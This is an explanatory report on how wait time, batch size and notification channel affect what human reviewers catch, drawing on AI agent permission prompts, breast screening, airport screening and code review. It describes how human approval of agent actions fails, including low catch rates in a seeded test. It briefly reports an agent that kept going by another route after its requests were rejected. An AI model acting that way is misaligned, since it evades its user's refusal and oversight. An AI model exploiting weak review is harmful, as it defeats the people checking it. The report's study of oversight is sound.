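# How Approval Delay, Batch Size and Notification Channel Affect What Human Reviewers Catch

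## What are approval latency and batching, and how is a reviewer's catch rate measured?

In many fields, people check work before or after it takes effect. Programmers review each other's code changes, radiologists read mammograms, and moderators examine posts. Users of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money, decide which of those actions may go ahead. All of these reviewers can miss real problems, and how many they miss may depend on how long a request waits, how many items they handle together, and the notification channel, which is how a request reaches them (a pop-up, a phone message, an inbox or a dashboard).

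Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a bug to fix and then goes into an hour-long meeting. Ten minutes into the meeting, the agent needs to run a command, and a permission prompt appears on the programmer's screen, but nobody is there to answer it. A permission prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one action an agent is about to take. In the manual mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a few possible answers.

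Under blocking approval, the agent cannot run the command or do other work until the programmer decides, so it sits idle for fifty minutes. This arrangement is common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 pause at some point for a person's approval.

Under asynchronous review, the agent keeps working without waiting for the reviewer's decision. It might run the command at once and leave the programmer a log to check after the meeting. Or it might prepare the command, set it aside and work on another part of the bug, in which case the command is called a held action. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a design that could support this, in which the system suspends a risky request, saves a snapshot of its parameters and requests approval. Once the snapshot is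 saved, the agent can keep working while the action waits.

Developers do not use these words consistently. *Sema Code* (2026) describes software for embedding coding agents in other products. The software's "asynchronous approval protocol" keeps the agent's engine paused until the user decides, so it is blocking approval by the definitions above, even though the messages travel asynchronously.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a prompt state what happens if the user never responds, and that the agent pause in that case rather than proceed. If the agent proceeds, every unanswered request counts as an approval, and the reviewer catches nothing in those requests.

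### Waiting and looking

Approval latency is the time from a request for review to the reviewer's decision. It has three parts: the time the reviewer takes to notice the request, the time the request waits behind others, and the time the reviewer takes to decide. Suppose an agent asks a programmer to approve a command at 10:10, but the programmer is in a meeting and doesn't see the request until 11:00. The programmer spends six minutes on earlier requests from other agents, then reads the command for thirty seconds and answers. The latency is 56.5 minutes, and the programmer spent less than 1% of that time reading the command.

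Time to notice depends mostly on the notification channel and on what else the reviewer is doing. Time in the queue depends on how fast requests arrive and how fast reviewers clear them. Both delay the decision without informing it, whereas the reviewer gathers evidence during deciding time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists insufficient presentation time as one factor that can stop a person from detecting a problem.

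However, a longer look helps only if the reviewer can see the relevant information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Spending longer on the command itself would not reveal a problem in that code, though opening the script might.

"Slow review" can therefore mean that requests wait too long, which is usually a manager's complaint, or that reviewers look harder, which is what a safety researcher recommends. An average latency figure doesn't separate waiting time from reading time. If the programmer above halved the reading time to fifteen seconds, latency would hardly change, even though the time spent on actual review would be cut in half.

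### Many decisions in one sitting, or one decision for many items

"Batch" is ambiguous too. It can mean a set of items that a reviewer works through in one sitting, deciding on each separately. Wang and colleagues point out that a single coding task can trigger dozens of permission prompts. A user who answers all of them in an afternoon has reviewed a batch in this sense. "Batch" can also mean a set of items that one decision settles. Some systems bundle several related operations into one request. Others use plan approval, where the reviewer makes one decision on the agent's whole plan before the agent starts.

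A single answer to a prompt can also approve a batch of no fixed size, made up of actions the agent has not yet proposed. For example, Claude Code offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". When the prompt is for a command, the resulting rule normally applies to later sessions in the same code repository, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The two kinds of batch can go wrong in different ways. In a long sitting, the reviewer's attention or standards may drift between the first item and the last. When one decision covers many items, a careless approval lets through every harmful item in the batch, and a justified rejection also holds up the harmless ones.

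Bundling also changes prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are truly harmful or faulty. If 5 of 1,000 actions are harmful, prevalence is 0.5%. If the same actions are grouped into 50 bundles of 20, as many as five bundles contain something harmful, so prevalence per decision can reach 10% even though the agent's behaviour is the same. This matters when comparing figures for bundles with figures for single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which may well be right. But a plan also contains more to object to, and a user can reject one simply because they wanted something else.

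### Catches, false alarms and the two quantities behind them

The catch rate, which other fields call sensitivity or the hit rate, is the share of harmful or faulty items that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags. Most confusion about the two rates comes from their different denominators.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 4%. The counts, to the nearest whole action, are:

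| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless | 40 | 955 | 995 |
| Total | 43 | 957 | 1,000 |

Only 3 of the 43 flags, about 7%, point to a real problem. A reviewer can do a decent job and still usually be wrong when they object.

The approval rate is 957 in 1,000, or 96%. Now keep the number of flags at 43 and imagine a reviewer who catches all five harmful actions and wrongly flags 38 others. The approval rate is still 96%. It is also 96% for a reviewer who catches none of the five and wrongly flags 43. In general:

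approval rate = 1 − [prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate]

If 0.5% of actions are harmful, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point, because the approval rate depends almost entirely on how reviewers handle harmless actions.

Catch rate and false alarm rate tend to rise and fall together, because a reviewer can catch more simply by objecting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint sounds and sights, separates skill from readiness to object. It assumes that each item leaves the reviewer with some impression of danger, stronger on average for harmful items but overlapping with the impression that harmless ones leave. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal cutoff. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*,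 give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is how well the reviewer tells harmful items from harmless ones, whatever their readiness to flag; zero means no better than chance. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer demands before flagging. A higher value means fewer flags of both kinds. (Some authors drop the minus sign, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does in its formula, and this reverses the meaning of c.)

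For the reviewer in the example, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75. That gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.75. The encyclopedia's own illustration has two people with almost exactly the same discrimination and lower cutoffs. Put them in front of the same 1,000 actions and the results look nothing alike:

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Harmful actions caught, of 5 | Harmless actions flagged, of 995 | Approval rate |
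|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | about 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 40 | 96% |
| 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 | 4.2 on average | 159 | 84% |
| 98% | 50% | about 2 | −1 | 4.9 on average | 498 | 50% |

The three are equally good at spotting danger, but they differ in how many needless interruptions they will accept to avoid a miss. The right number depends on how much harm a miss would do.

Reviewers who miss things because d′ is low need better information, more time or more training. If they miss things because c is high, they may need a different instruction or incentive, or a different mix of items, since people can become less ready to flag problems when problems are rare. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI models that check recommendations, and sets out two rival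 predictions about long, rigorous-looking work logs. The logs might make the checker gullible, which lowers d′, or suspicious, which moves the criterion and raises false alarms on sound work. Accuracy could fall in either case.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and that equal width is often doubtful. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% also have no finite z, which is a problem when harmful items are rare. If there are only five, a reviewer may well catch them all. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of harmful items and to the number of harmless items. Estimates from small samples are still imprecise after this correction, since three catches out of five are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

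### When a catch comes too late

A timely catch is one made while the harm can still be prevented or undone. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), ties effective oversight to outcomes, specifically "preventing or mitigating harm". By that standard, a reviewer who spots a leaked password an hour after strangers copied it has made a catch but provided little effective oversight.

Suppose the agent in the worked example runs everything immediately and the reviewer reads the log later, catching the same three harmful actions. One of them was an email to a customer, which can't be unsent by then, so the catch rate is still 60% but the timely catch rate is 40%. Under blocking approval both would be 60%, however long the reviewer was away. Time to notice and time in the queue therefore keep the agent idle under blocking approval, but reduce the chance of repairing the harm when the agent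 doesn't wait.

How much this matters depends on how many actions have lasting effects. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's research on its own agents found few such actions, one example being messages to outside recipients. Pan and Hou's design separates irreversible actions from ordinary changes to data and requires a preview before each irreversible action.

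Refusing an action does not always stop the agent, either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, rejected several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

### Why the easy measures are weak

Organisations seldom know their reviewers' catch rate, so they use numbers that software logs automatically. The approval rate is the most tempting of these. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate could come from careful users whose agent behaves well, or from users who approve prompts without checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

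The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, has the same defect because it combines catches with false alarms. In the worked example, it is 4.3%, from 3 catches and 40 false alarms. A rise could mean that reviewers are catching a larger share of bad proposals, that they are raising more false alarms, or that the agent is making more bad proposals.

Response time usually combines the time taken to notice a request, the time it spends in a queue and the time taken to decide, so a prompt left open during a fifty-minute meeting can be mistaken for one that was reviewed for fifty minutes. A long response time therefore doesn't show that the review was careful, although a response faster than anyone could read the text does show that the reviewer didn't read it. Comment counts, a popular measure in code review, count a remark about spacing the same as the discovery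 of a security hole. A reviewer may also leave no comments because there were no problems to find.

Counting misses directly is hard because a miss looks like a correct approval until the harm surfaces, if it ever does. In the example, two of the 957 approved actions are harmful. An auditor who rechecked a random 100 of the 957 without error would have about an 80% chance of finding neither. Incident reports are not enough to calculate a catch rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of its 290 reports partly to failures of user review. Those reports are useful for learning how review fails, but nobody knows how many harmful actions users stopped, or how many did damage that went unreported.

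Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows which items are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 known overreach actions that appeared in permission prompts, a catch rate of about 60%. Anthropic ran a seeded test, which places a known problem among real items to see whether reviewers catch it. It replaced the text of one prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. That rate could not have been inferred from the 97% approval rate among Anthropic's ordinary users.

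Even a seeded test gives only the rate at which reviewers catch dangerous commands, and the formulas also need the rate at which they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic does not report the second rate for its testers. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 10%, it would be about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

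## Do reviewers miss more as a batch gets longer?

Over a long batch, a reviewer could get worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones (a lower d′) or less willing to flag anything (a higher c). The best evidence on which of these happens comes from breast screening, where specialists read mammograms in batches, software logs the order and time of each decision, and follow-up tests show which women had cancer.

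The expectation that reviewers get worse over time goes back to the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for work that needs constant vigilance. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 studies of it in Medline, but only four from real working conditions. In the classic laboratory tasks, the signal is brief and the experimenter controls when it comes, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides.

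### The English trial

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recommend recalling her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Both readers normally go through the batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, both will be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy by having one reader go through the batch in reverse order.

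The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned readers to go through each batch in the same order or in opposite orders, and the median batch held 35 women. Earlier records had suggested that opposite orders might find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes a gain of 0.05 points.

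The readers' individual decisions are more informative, because a remedy can fail for reasons unrelated to attention. The share of women a single reader wanted to recall fell by more than a quarter, from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth. The odds of finding a cancer hardly changed (odds ratio 0.987, with an interval from 0.929 to 1.048).

This analysis was exploratory and had two limitations. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, so it may end before the vigilance decrement has fully developed, which usually takes 25 to 35 minutes. The trial also counted only the cancers that screening found.

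The 2024 paper reanalysed the trial's data and addressed both gaps. Many readers had gone straight from one batch to the next, so the researchers treated everything a reader examined without a 20-minute pause as a single run, and analysed runs of up to 200 women. They also included 2,046 cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening. The modelled recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.69% at the hundredth woman and 3.24% at the two-hundredth, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Recalls fell in the same way among readers who took the batch in reverse order, so the decline wasn't caused by differences between the women at the top of the list and those further down.

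Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in cancer detection and concluded that programmes should let readers examine up to 200 women in a row if they wish. Their English data are consistent with no decline, but also with a modest one. In their model, each further five women multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to an 8% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

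### Three million readings in Norway

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that the catch rate of radiologists in Norway declined modestly as a batch got longer. They analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists and treated a batch as over when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. The raw catch rate was 93.2% for the first three cases in a batch and 83.7% for cases beyond the sixty-sixth.

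Most of that gap probably comes from how cases reached the readers. Radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch and 3.8 beyond position 66. When a batch held only one case, they flagged 47.7 per 1,000. Cancers would not cluster this way if cases were read in random order. Backmann and colleagues think that when waiting times were long, radiographers or the first reader sometimes told the next reader about a suspicious case, and that reader took it first. A cancer that a colleague has already pointed out is easy to catch, and reading it early leaves fewer cancers for later in the batch.

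Their adjusted analysis therefore drops the first three positions and controls for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists. The table below gives its catch and false alarm rates, the d′ and c calculated from them, and the results those rates would produce in 200,000 readings, 1,000 of which show cancer.

| Position in batch | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Cancers missed, of 1,000 | Harmless cases flagged, of 199,000 |
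|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 | 114 | 10,348 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 | 141 | 8,159 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 | 176 | 6,368 |

Discrimination (d′) barely changes, while the criterion (c) more than doubles. If d′ had stayed at 2.83 while c rose as it did, the catch rate at position 300 would still have fallen to 83.0%, so the radiologists' growing reluctance to flag accounts for nearly all of the fall. For each extra cancer they missed, they spared about 64 women a false alarm.

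These catch rates are too high because the study leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed. Since both usually read in the same order, both were probably more reluctant to flag the same late cases, and the true fall may be steeper than the table shows. If the two readers missed cancers independently and at equal rates, measured catch rates of 88.6% and 82.4% would correspond to true rates of about 87% and 79%. In that case, d′ would fall by 0.11 instead of 0.05, and the shift in c would still account for most of the drop in catch rate. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, which would make the true rates lower still.

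The English and Norwegian results conflict less than the papers' abstracts suggest. Between positions 10 and 200, the rate at which Norwegian radiologists correctly flagged cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, a 10% drop that is well within the English confidence interval. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest instead that readers in both countries raised their cutoffs, but that the Norwegians started from a point where doing so made them miss more cancers. The false alarm rates don't obviously support that explanation. They began at about 4.3% in England and 5.2% in Norway. For a given d′, the lower English rate implies a stricter cutoff, and raising a stricter cutoff further loses more catches. The populations and the time between screenings also differ, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

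### Why readers flag less

Readers speed up as they move through a batch. In Norway, the median reading took 35 seconds at position 10, 27 seconds at position 60 and 23 seconds at position 150. Backmann and colleagues estimate that reading time accounts for only 17% of the link between position and correct flags, and 8% of the link between position and false alarms. Making readers slow down might recover some of the cancers missed later in a batch, but probably not most of them.

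Expectation is another possible explanation, since a long run of harmless cases can lead a reader to expect another one (the prevalence effect, discussed in its own section below). Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which readers stop searching sooner and demand more evidence. Breaks partly undo the change. After at least eight hours away from reading, English readers began by recalling 5% of women. When the researchers counted any pause of 20 minutes or more as a break, the starting rate was 4.7%. In England, then, false alarms rose again after a break, with no measurable gain in cancers found.

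Some of the change at the very start of a batch may be real improvement. *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading* (Abbey, Bandos and colleagues, 2024) examined breast tomosynthesis, a layered, three-dimensional form of mammography. The study covered 121,652 exams and 15 radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*). After three exams, the adjusted false alarm rate had dropped from 11.5% to 9.4%. If readers had only become less willing to flag exams, a drop that large would have come with a fall in the catch rate from 82.6% to roughly 79.5%. The catch rate for later exams was 84.2%, and its difference from the first exam could easily be chance. Abbey and colleagues attribute the pattern to perceptual adaptation, meaning that the eye adjusts to the look of the images. An editorial published with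 the study suggested that readers might also be recalibrating their cutoffs.

### When someone else sets the pace

Airport baggage screeners have less freedom than mammogram readers, who decide for themselves how long to look and when to rest, and screeners do miss more over time when the bags come quickly. European rules limit them to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a stretch. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) got permission for 22 screeners to work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. Airports run seeded tests all day by projecting stored images of forbidden items onto X-rays of real luggage, so the researchers knew how many of these items each screener caught.

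The catch rate held steady at low and average workloads, but at high workloads screeners sped up and caught fewer of the planted items as the session went on. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016). When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it did not fall at a slower pace.

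Neither result separates changes in discrimination (how well people tell targets from harmless items) from changes in criterion (how readily they flag an item). Screeners in the 2023 study also sent fewer bags for hand search as time passed, which suggests they needed stronger evidence to flag a bag, but the airport's data did not show which of the searched bags were harmless. Although the sessions were nominally an hour long, screeners could stop when they felt tired, and the average session lasted 35 minutes.

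Results from artificial test sets resemble the airport results more than those from the breast clinic. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six radiology experiments. According to Backmann and colleagues' summary, catch rates and false alarm rates both fell in sequences of 60 to 100 chest X-rays, bone X-rays or chest CT scans, but not in sequences of 27 to 50 mammograms. In a training study of abbreviated breast MRI, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers read more than 50 scans in one batch. An MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram, so readers may tire sooner. Participants in experiments also know that no patient will suffer if they miss something.

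### Batches compared with reading one at a time

Having radiologists read each mammogram as it comes in would avoid long batches, but most comparisons suggest that it produces more false alarms. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) covered about 90,000 exams. For standard digital mammograms, radiologists recalled 9.98% of women when they read in batches and 11.3% when they read amid interruptions. For tomosynthesis, the figures were 6.98% and 8.30%. Cancer detection did not differ significantly for either type of exam.

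A Boston hospital switched from reading mammograms live to reading them offline in batches when it reopened after the first wave of COVID-19. The same 17 radiologists flagged 8.9% of exams before the switch and 7.8% after, according to AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates*. The drop came from radiologists who had been flagging more than 10% of exams. Their combined rate fell from 12.7% to 9.7%, while the others' rates did not change significantly.

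Backmann and colleagues cite two 2005 comparisons, by Burnside and colleagues and by Ghate and colleagues, as showing fewer recalls with uninterrupted batches and no effect on cancer detection. According to AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification*, the Ghate team thinks that pressure, distraction and the convenience of having the patient still there during immediate reading encourage radiologists to order another image instead of making up their minds. The exception is *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics* (Winkler, Freer and colleagues, 2019), which found a recall rate of 6.5% with batches and 5.3% with immediate reading, a difference that was not statistically significant.

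These studies measure false alarms much better than misses. The Boston radiologists found 51 cancers in the live period (7.2 per 1,000 exams) and 47 in the batch period (6.3 per 1,000). Those counts are too small to detect a loss of one cancer in ten, roughly what the Norwegian radiologists lost by position 200. Most of the comparisons also changed several things at once, because live reading tends to come with telephone calls, waiting patients and other work. They are clearer evidence for protecting readers from interruption than for any particular batch size.

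### The rest of the working day

Evidence on whole shifts is less consistent. Backmann and colleagues cite their own earlier study of Norwegian screening, in which catch rates and false alarm rates both fell as the day went on, as they do within a batch. But The ASCO Post's *Role of Radiologist Experience and Fatigue Level in Recommending Additional Imaging* describes research in which less experienced radiologists asked for more follow-up images later in the day.

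*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, cites findings that, among radiologists in general, errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. It also cites major discrepancy rates in MRI and CT angiography of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, by contrast, found that emergency reports needed correction no more often at night than by day. Those radiologists handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, so the lighter load may have offset the effect of the late hour.

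Different patients turn up at different times, which weakens comparisons by time of day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by comparing nurses at a Swedish telephone advice service. Nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses starting an afternoon shift take calls there from the same queue in practically random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had handled about four.

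If tired people take mental shortcuts, the morning nurses should have given their own usual urgency rating more often or chosen higher ratings to be safe, but they did neither. Ratings also didn't differ before and after breaks, and in every main test the data favoured "no difference" by a factor of more than 22. The researchers had seen a pattern that could have been mistaken for fatigue when they sorted their pilot data only by time of day. The study didn't check whether ratings were correct, so it can't rule out a rise in errors that leaves the overall spread of ratings unchanged.

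### Limits on how much one person may review

Regulators and professional bodies set limits anyway, often on little direct evidence. According to European breast screening guidelines from 2006, performance starts to deteriorate after 30 to 40 minutes, which implies a batch of at most about 120 mammograms. Backmann and colleagues describe such recommendations as mainly expert opinion. Buser and colleagues looked for the source of the 20-minute airport limit and found only a security expert's belief that it came from vigilance research. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer recommends uninterrupted batches in *Improving ACRs* and reports that organisations set batch sizes ranging from 40 to 100 scans.

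Backmann and colleagues suggest a cutoff of 60 to 70 mammograms. Their results show no drop at that point, and their model could not have shown one because it fits a smooth curve through all positions. The figure relies on an eye-tracking study in which radiologists blinked more after 20 tomosynthesis exams, or about 23 minutes, the time it takes to read about 60 ordinary mammograms.

Cervical screening has some of the strictest rules. British guidance calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, who argue against applying the vigilance decrement to a job without evidence from that job. US federal laboratory rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, and proportionally fewer for anyone who spends less than eight hours on them. This works out to 12.5 slides an hour, or nearly five minutes each, so the rule limits pace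 as well as volume. The airport studies support limiting pace, but the mammography studies give little reason to expect detection to drop sharply after any particular number of items.

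## How do the size and speed of a code review affect the defects found?

In a code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change (a "pull request" on sites such as GitHub) before it is merged into the team's shared code. The merge usually has to wait for approval because a faulty change could break everyone's work, but the author can work on something else in the meantime, so the change is a held action.

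The best-known advice on how much code to review at once comes from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. It studied about 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines of code, by 50 developers at Cisco who used its tool for ten months. SmartBear's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* (AgileConnection), recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 minutes, or 90 at most.

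The size and speed limits come from charts of defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply above 200 lines and at high reading speeds, and SmartBear concluded that reviewers were missing more defects. The one-hour limit comes mainly from combining the other two, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

### The trouble with counting defects per line

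Defects per line equals defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour. If reviewers find defects at a steady hourly rate, anyone who reads twice as fast will score half the density, whatever the state of the code. SmartBear's data apparently came close to this. A blog post, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, goes through the book chapter behind the article and reports that SmartBear considered the hourly rate constant across reviews. In 94% of reviews it was below 20 defects an hour, whatever the size. ("Constant" is generous, given that 61% of the 300 reviews SmartBear sampled found no defects at all.)

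Density also falls with size if reviewers spend about as long on a large change as on a small one. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour:

| Change | Review time | Defects present | Defects found | Found per 1,000 lines | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lines | 1 hour | 20 | 15 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 800 lines | 1 hour | 40 | 15 | 18.75 | 37.5% |
| 800 lines | 2 hours | 40 | 30 | 37.5 | 75% |
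| 800 lines of cleaner code | 1 hour | 20 | 15 | 18.75 | 75% |

When the reviewer spends only an hour on the 800-line change, the density of defects found and the catch rate both halve. A second hour restores both without splitting the change, so the drop came from too little time rather than the size of the change. With cleaner code, the density is just as low even though the reviewer has caught 75% of the defects. The number of lines, hours and defects found is therefore not enough to determine whether a reviewer who covered 800 lines in an hour caught 37.5% of the defects or 75%.

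SmartBear's Cisco study did not measure what share of defects reviewers found, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. People still often quote the advice on review size and speed with the claim that a review within the recommended limits finds 70–90% of defects.

Larger reviews may still be worse for other reasons. According to the blog post, SmartBear found no clear link between the size of a change and reading speed, so lack of time may not explain the whole drop. Some small reviews also had unusually high hourly rates. But defect density is erratic for small changes, where one defect in ten lines counts as 100 per 1,000 lines, and the charts can't show how much of the drop reflects worse reviewing.

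SmartBear interpreted low defect density in opposite ways. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and those reviews found hardly any defects. Here SmartBear concluded that the code was cleaner because its authors had noticed and fixed mistakes while writing the notes. It considered whether the notes had made reviewers too ready to agree, but rejected the idea after reading 300 annotated reviews, in which many reviewers argued with the author. The blogger found the explanation SmartBear rejected more believable. Counting the defects left in the code after review could have settled the question.

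### Reading speed

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used records from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write a series of small programs, review their own work and log every defect. The logs include defects found after the review, so the researchers could estimate the share of defects that reviews caught. In two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, reading speed mattered even after the researchers accounted for the programmer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, programmers found more than half of the defects in their code.

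In an earlier analysis of data from the same course, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) found moderately lower catch rates for faster code reviews, with 42–44% for those above 200 lines an hour and 52–55% for slower ones. When Paulk controlled for ability, program size and coding time, each extra hour of review per 1,000 lines went with a catch rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher. By that estimate, slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 would add 10 to 20 points. Program size had no significant effect. The model explained only about a tenth of the variation between reviews, and Paulk found no speed at which performance changed abruptly.

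These programmers chose their own reading speed, so slower reading could partly be a result of finding more defects. A reviewer who finds a defect has to stop, work out what is wrong and write it down. For this reason, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) left preparation time out of their statistical model in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*.

Paulk also studied 162 team inspections from a professional project that maintained a high-reliability system and found that speed had no significant effect. Teams that exceeded the recommended 250 lines an hour caught 72% of known defects, compared with 61% for slower teams, a difference that could be due to chance. Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a hasty inspection did little damage. But each inspection also had several readers, usually four to eight, and one reader's haste matters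 less if another is likely to spot the same defect. The evidence for slowing down is therefore stronger for a person reviewing code alone, which is closer to what most users of coding agents do.

### First file, last file

Reviewers may give some parts of a change less attention than others, even in a small review. Most review tools list files alphabetically, and many people start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in the list affects what reviewers catch.

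In one experiment, 106 participants, most of them software developers, were asked to review a change of five files with one defect in the first file and another in the last. One defect was an `if` statement that overlooked a case described in the documentation. The other was a missing `break`, which made the program continue into the wrong instructions. The order of the two defects was chosen at random.

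| Planted defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference was statistically significant for the overlooked case but not for the missing `break`. However, the experiment was too small to rule out an equally large effect for the `break`. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most did not believe that the file's position had affected them.

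The five files totalled roughly 250 lines, well below SmartBear's maximum of 400, so keeping a change small doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will examine all of it equally well. The effect also appeared within a single short task, whereas the declines in mammography built up over dozens or hundreds of cases. Fregnan and colleagues did not report false alarms by file, so we can't tell whether participants became worse at recognising defects or less willing to flag them, although the difference in viewing time suggests that they at least looked less.

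Real projects show the same pattern in comments. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files listed later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after they adjusted for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test.

It is harder to establish whether reviewers then miss more defects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. The measure is crude because a file can need a bug fix for reasons unrelated to the previous review. The rate is above 50% even for first files, so this probably happens often. The files at the end of a list may also differ from those at the start, because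 alphabetical order isn't random.

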